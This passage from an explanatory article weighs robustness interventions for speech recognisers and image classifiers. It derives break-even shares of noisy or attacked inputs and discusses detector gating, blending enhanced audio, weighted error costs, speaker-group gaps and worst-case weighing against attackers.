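The right-hand side is the break-even share of noisy recordings. Intervention B in the invented table loses 4 points on clean speech and gains 12 on noisy speech, so its gain outweighs its loss when more than 25% of recordings are noisy.

If $G$ is negative and there is any loss on ordinary inputs, no share is large enough to make the intervention worthwhile. MetricGAN+ is an example, since it raised the error rate in all 40 comparisons that Chondhekar and colleagues made on medical speech. If $G$ is positive and $T$ is zero or negative, the intervention is worthwhile at any share.

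For Qwen3-Omni, the question-aware front end of Yin and colleagues raised the WER by 0.07 points on clean speech and lowered it by 1.81 points at −10 dB. The loss and gain cancel out when 0.07 / 1.88, or about 3.7%, of the words are at −10 dB and the rest are clean. This break-even share is of words rather than recordings because WER counts words. It rises quickly if the noise is milder.

| Level of the disturbed recordings | Gain in WER (points) | Break-even share |
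|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 1.81 | 3.7% |
| −5 dB | 1.07 | 6.1% |
| 0 dB | 0.26 | 21% |
| 5 dB | 0.07 | 50% |
| 10 dB | 0.00 | None |

EchoDistill, which trains a model to answer noisy recordings as it would clean ones, has a higher break-even threshold. Luo and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 1.25 points at 10 dB and raised it by 6.00 points at −10 dB. If all inputs were at one of those two levels, the gain would offset the loss when about 17% were at −10 dB.

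Both results depend on noisy point estimates. A loss of 0.07 points is seven words in 10,000, and if the true loss were 0.2 points, the front end's break-even share would be 10% instead of 3.7%. If EchoDistill changed the correctness of 10% of the 1,200 answers at 10 dB, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 0.5 points to a loss of about 3.0, so the break-even share could be anywhere from zero to a third. On completely clean recordings EchoDistill gained a point, so it would produce a net gain on any mixture of clean and −10 dB recordings.

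Real recordings vary in noise level, so an operator can find the average change by multiplying the change at each level by the share of recordings at that level and adding the results. The table does this for two invented services, using EchoDistill's measured changes.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in accuracy | Recordings, service 1 | Recordings, service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | +6.00 | 2% | 5% |
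| −5 dB | +2.08 | 5% | 10% |
| 0 dB | +1.17 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 dB | +0.08 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 dB | −1.25 | 50% | 40% |
| **Average change** | | **−0.2 points** | **+0.2 points** |

EchoDistill harms one service and helps the other, even though the two differ only modestly. An operator therefore needs to measure the noise in its own recordings before deciding whether to use EchoDistill.

### Using the intervention only when a detector reports noise

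A detector can reduce the loss by sending only noisy inputs through the intervention. Suppose it catches a share $h$ of disturbed inputs and misfires on a share $f$ of the others. The intervention then pays when

$$p > \frac{fT}{fT + hG}$$

Assuming the detector catches 90% of disturbed inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, EchoDistill's break-even share falls from 17% to about 2.3%. However, the operator has to keep both the original and the retrained model available. Because the detector misses a tenth of the disturbed inputs, using the retrained model for everything is better when noise is very common.

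| Share of inputs at −10 dB | Retrained model for everything | Retrained model when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.1 points | 0.0 |
| 10% | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 20% | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| 80% | +4.6 | +4.3 |

With these rates, the detector stops being worthwhile at a share of about 65%. This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to how much the intervention helps or harms each recording. If the detector errs mostly on the recordings that the intervention damages most, the true threshold will be higher.

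*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical test of denoising for FarmerChat, a farming advice service whose users ask questions aloud in Hindi, Telugu or Odia, often near a tractor or a pump. The researchers put the denoiser DeepFilterNet3 in front of four recognisers and limited its noise reduction to 6 dB. The table gives the change in WER in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

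| Recogniser | High noise (94 clips) | Medium noise (553 clips) | All clips (2,673) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −14.7 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| IndicConformer | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Azure Speech | +3.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Sarvam saaras:v3 | +6.1 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Gemini's large gain on high-noise clips almost disappears in the overall average because only 94 clips, or 3.5%, had high noise. If all clips were equally long, denoising only those 94 would have lowered the overall WER by about 0.5 points instead of 0.3. Of these, 28 improved, 20 got worse and 46 stayed the same, so a few clips account for most of the gain. Even a perfect noise detector would not help Azure or Sarvam, because denoising raised their error rates on the noisiest clips. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend deciding for each recogniser separately whether to denoise.

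These runs used noise labels that came with the recordings, so they don't test a live detector. In deployment, a gate based on simple measurements of the waveform skips about 76% of recordings.

The same service shows how much a detector's accuracy matters. Another step keeps only the farmer's voice, which helps when several people speak but can cut off the farmer's first words. On 149 pilot clips, Singh and colleagues ran this step only when a second person spoke for at least a second. That rule correctly identified whether a clip had several speakers 76% of the time, and a score for how well the transcript captured the farmer's words rose from 0.678 to 0.686. A simpler rule that counted speakers was right 69% of the time, and the score was lower than without the step.

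### Switching and blending

Speech researchers have built several systems that choose between the original and the enhanced recording. In *Learning to Enhance or Not*, Sato, Ochiai and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to switch between the two when two people talk at once. They had found that enhancement could hurt speech recognition even when the voices overlapped completely, depending on how loud the other voice and the noise were. Ochiai and colleagues report that this kind of switching improved recognition.

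*Bridging the Gap* (2024) uses observation adding instead, which blends the original recording back into the enhanced one. Its system predicts the noise level and gives the original more weight when there is less noise. That weight never falls below 0.6, because Whisper is already robust to noise.

Noise level alone is a poor guide to the right weight. Li and colleagues tested a rule that sets the weight from noise level alone on VoiceBank-DEMAND recordings with Whisper, using the true signal-to-noise ratio so that prediction errors could not affect the result.

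| Input to Whisper | WER with Demucs | WER with MP-SENet |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 3.12% | 3.12% |
| Enhanced recording | 3.91% | 2.34% |
| Blend by noise level, original at least 0.6 | 2.94% | 2.51% |
| Blend by noise level, no minimum | 3.68% | 2.40% |

The minimum weight helped with Demucs, the weaker enhancer, and hurt slightly with MP-SENet. The right weight depends on how well the enhancer worked, which can't be inferred from the noise level. Cui and colleagues found a larger failure when they tested a similar module on CHiME-4 with the enhancer DCCRN. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 4.66% on the noisy recordings and 6.87% on the blends. Weights learned from predicted sound quality and actual word errors lowered the WER to 4.47%.

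The recogniser's confidence scores are more informative but can also mislead. Li and colleagues built a switch that picks whichever version gets the higher score. On real CHiME-4 recordings, with MP-SENet as the enhancer, Whisper's WER was 7.55% with the switch, worse than the 6.48% on untouched recordings. Blending the two versions according to the same scores gave 5.86%.

Their analysis of Parakeet suggests why. In 1,099 of 2,640 recordings, one version had a lower WER than the other, and Parakeet was more confident about the worse version in 240 of them. Blending beat switching in 130 of those 240 and lost in only four. When Parakeet was more confident about the better version, switching won 67 times and blending 38, with ties in the rest. Blending therefore loses a little accuracy when the confidence scores favor the better version, but avoids much larger losses when they favor the worse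 one. Switching can still do better on a familiar kind of recording. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, Whisper had a WER of 2.01% with switching and 2.24% with blending.

### Errors with unequal costs

The break-even formula weights all errors equally. In a medical note, a wrong drug name can do far more harm than a missing "the", but WER counts each as one error, and so does the more lenient version that Chondhekar and colleagues used.

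Let $c$ be the cost of an average error that the intervention adds on ordinary inputs, relative to one that it removes on disturbed inputs. The break-even share becomes

$$p > \frac{cT}{cT + G}$$

With EchoDistill's figures, increasing $c$ from 1 to 4 raises the share from 17% to 45%. A medical service would face a ratio like this if an intervention corrected mostly filler words in noisy rooms but introduced mistakes in drug names in quiet ones.

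FarmerChat has the same problem with farming words. The most frequent confusion listed by Singh and colleagues is between *davā*, the Hindi word for medicine or pesticide, and *dāvā*, which means a claim and appears in its place. They use a weighted error rate, which divides the total weight of the errors by the total weight of the words in the reference transcript. Words for crops, pests and farming practices have a weight of 4, soil and weather 3, quantities and places 2, and all other words 1. In "when should I sow wheat", missing "should" gives a weighted error rate of 9% and missing "wheat" gives 36%, although the WER is 20% in both cases.

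The choice of measure can change which system looks best. In an earlier benchmark of Hindi recordings, the recogniser with the lowest WER came fifth on the weighted rate. But choosing the weights takes judgement, and a medical service should probably give quantities the highest weight, since a tenfold error in a dose can be as dangerous as the wrong drug.

A lower error rate may also not help the user. In a small pilot, Singh and colleagues gave cleaned and uncleaned transcripts of noisy questions to the model that writes FarmerChat's advice. A blind judge showed no preference for the answers based on cleaned transcripts, because on the hardest clips both versions were wrong in different ways.

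### Groups of speakers

The average word error rate (WER) can improve while a small group's gets worse. Women account for 5.8% of the recordings in one collection of Indian lectures. If a denoiser raised their WER by 5 points and lowered men's by 0.5, the average would still fall by about 0.2 points.

*DENOASR* (Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) compared denoisers on that collection and three others, placing them in front of a small Whisper model and a recogniser from Nvidia's NeMo toolkit. It measured the gap between the median WER for women and for men.

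| Denoising of every recording | Whisper: WER | Whisper: gap | NeMo: WER | NeMo: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58% | 2.28 points | 12.22% | 2.68 points |
| MetricGAN+ | 13.26% | 2.30 points | 14.38% | 3.88 points |
| Demucs, then a filter that removes low frequencies | 10.32% | 1.71 points | 11.98% | 2.28 points |

MetricGAN+ made NeMo less accurate and widened the gap between women and men by almost half. Demucs followed by the filter narrowed the gap for both recognisers. Rai and colleagues then applied this combination only to recordings with low estimated intelligibility, choosing the threshold on a small sample with transcripts. This narrowed the gap in all eight pairings of recogniser and collection.

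It also raised the overall WER in seven of the eight. On speeches from the European Parliament, for example, Whisper's gap fell from 0.22 points to zero while its WER rose from 6.52% to 7.14%. The results include the gap and the overall rate but not the rate for each group, so the gap may have closed partly because transcripts got worse for the better-served group. Tests for unequal effects should report each group's error rate before and after.

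Some groups can also encounter the disturbance more often than others. In the FarmerChat data, high noise is about four times as common in Odia recordings as in Hindi ones. Suppose 12% of Odia recordings and 3% of Hindi recordings were noisy, and an intervention did more good than harm only when the noisy share exceeded 5%. On average, it would help Odia speakers and harm Hindi speakers. If nine-tenths of the recordings were in Hindi and the rest in Odia, the overall noisy share would be 3.9%, so a single decision for the whole service would reject the intervention and deny Odia speakers the benefit. Deciding separately for each language avoids this and needs no noise detector.

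Sometimes users can choose between the original model and the retrained one. In tests by de Groot and colleagues, training Whisper on dysarthric speech made it more accurate for speakers with dysarthria but less accurate for typical speakers. A service could offer the retrained model as a setting and keep the original as the default.

### Attackers and the worst case

Relying on a break-even share means assuming that the disturbance will be about as common in future as it was in the past. That is roughly true of traffic noise, but attackers choose when and how to attack. A record with few attacks may only mean that nobody has tried yet, and one successful method can be copied thousands of times.

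Worst-case weighing ignores how often each condition occurs and ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any of the conditions considered. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack, while adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%. Adversarial training ranks higher under worst-case weighing because 45.8% is better than 0.8%. Under average weighing, it ranks higher only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images.

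The main objection is that adversarial training adds more errors than it prevents when attacks are rare. If attackers altered 100 of a million images, it would prevent about 45 errors on those 100 and add about 79,000 on the rest. It would be worthwhile only if an error under attack did at least 1,750 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is plausible for a system that approves large payments, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

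The worst case also depends on which attacks are considered. If an attacker may change an image without limit, every model fails and the rule ranks them equally. Researchers avoid this by setting a limit, such as 8/255 per colour value, but choosing one means judging which attacks are realistic, so worst-case weighing still relies partly on estimates of likelihood.

A more practical approach is to estimate the highest plausible share of inputs that are attacks and the harm a successful attack would do, then check whether the intervention is still worth the loss on ordinary inputs. In a system that handles payments, the potential harm will often justify a large loss even if attacks are rare. The estimated share should depend little on how frequent attacks were in the past, particularly if the system is about to become a more valuable target.

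Selective use is much less reliable against attackers. A detector that caught 90% of past attacks may catch almost none from someone who designs inputs to evade it, as happened to many early denoising defences. An attacker could also trigger the detector to make the system use its less accurate model. The catch rate in the formula should therefore come from tests in which the attackers know how the detector works.
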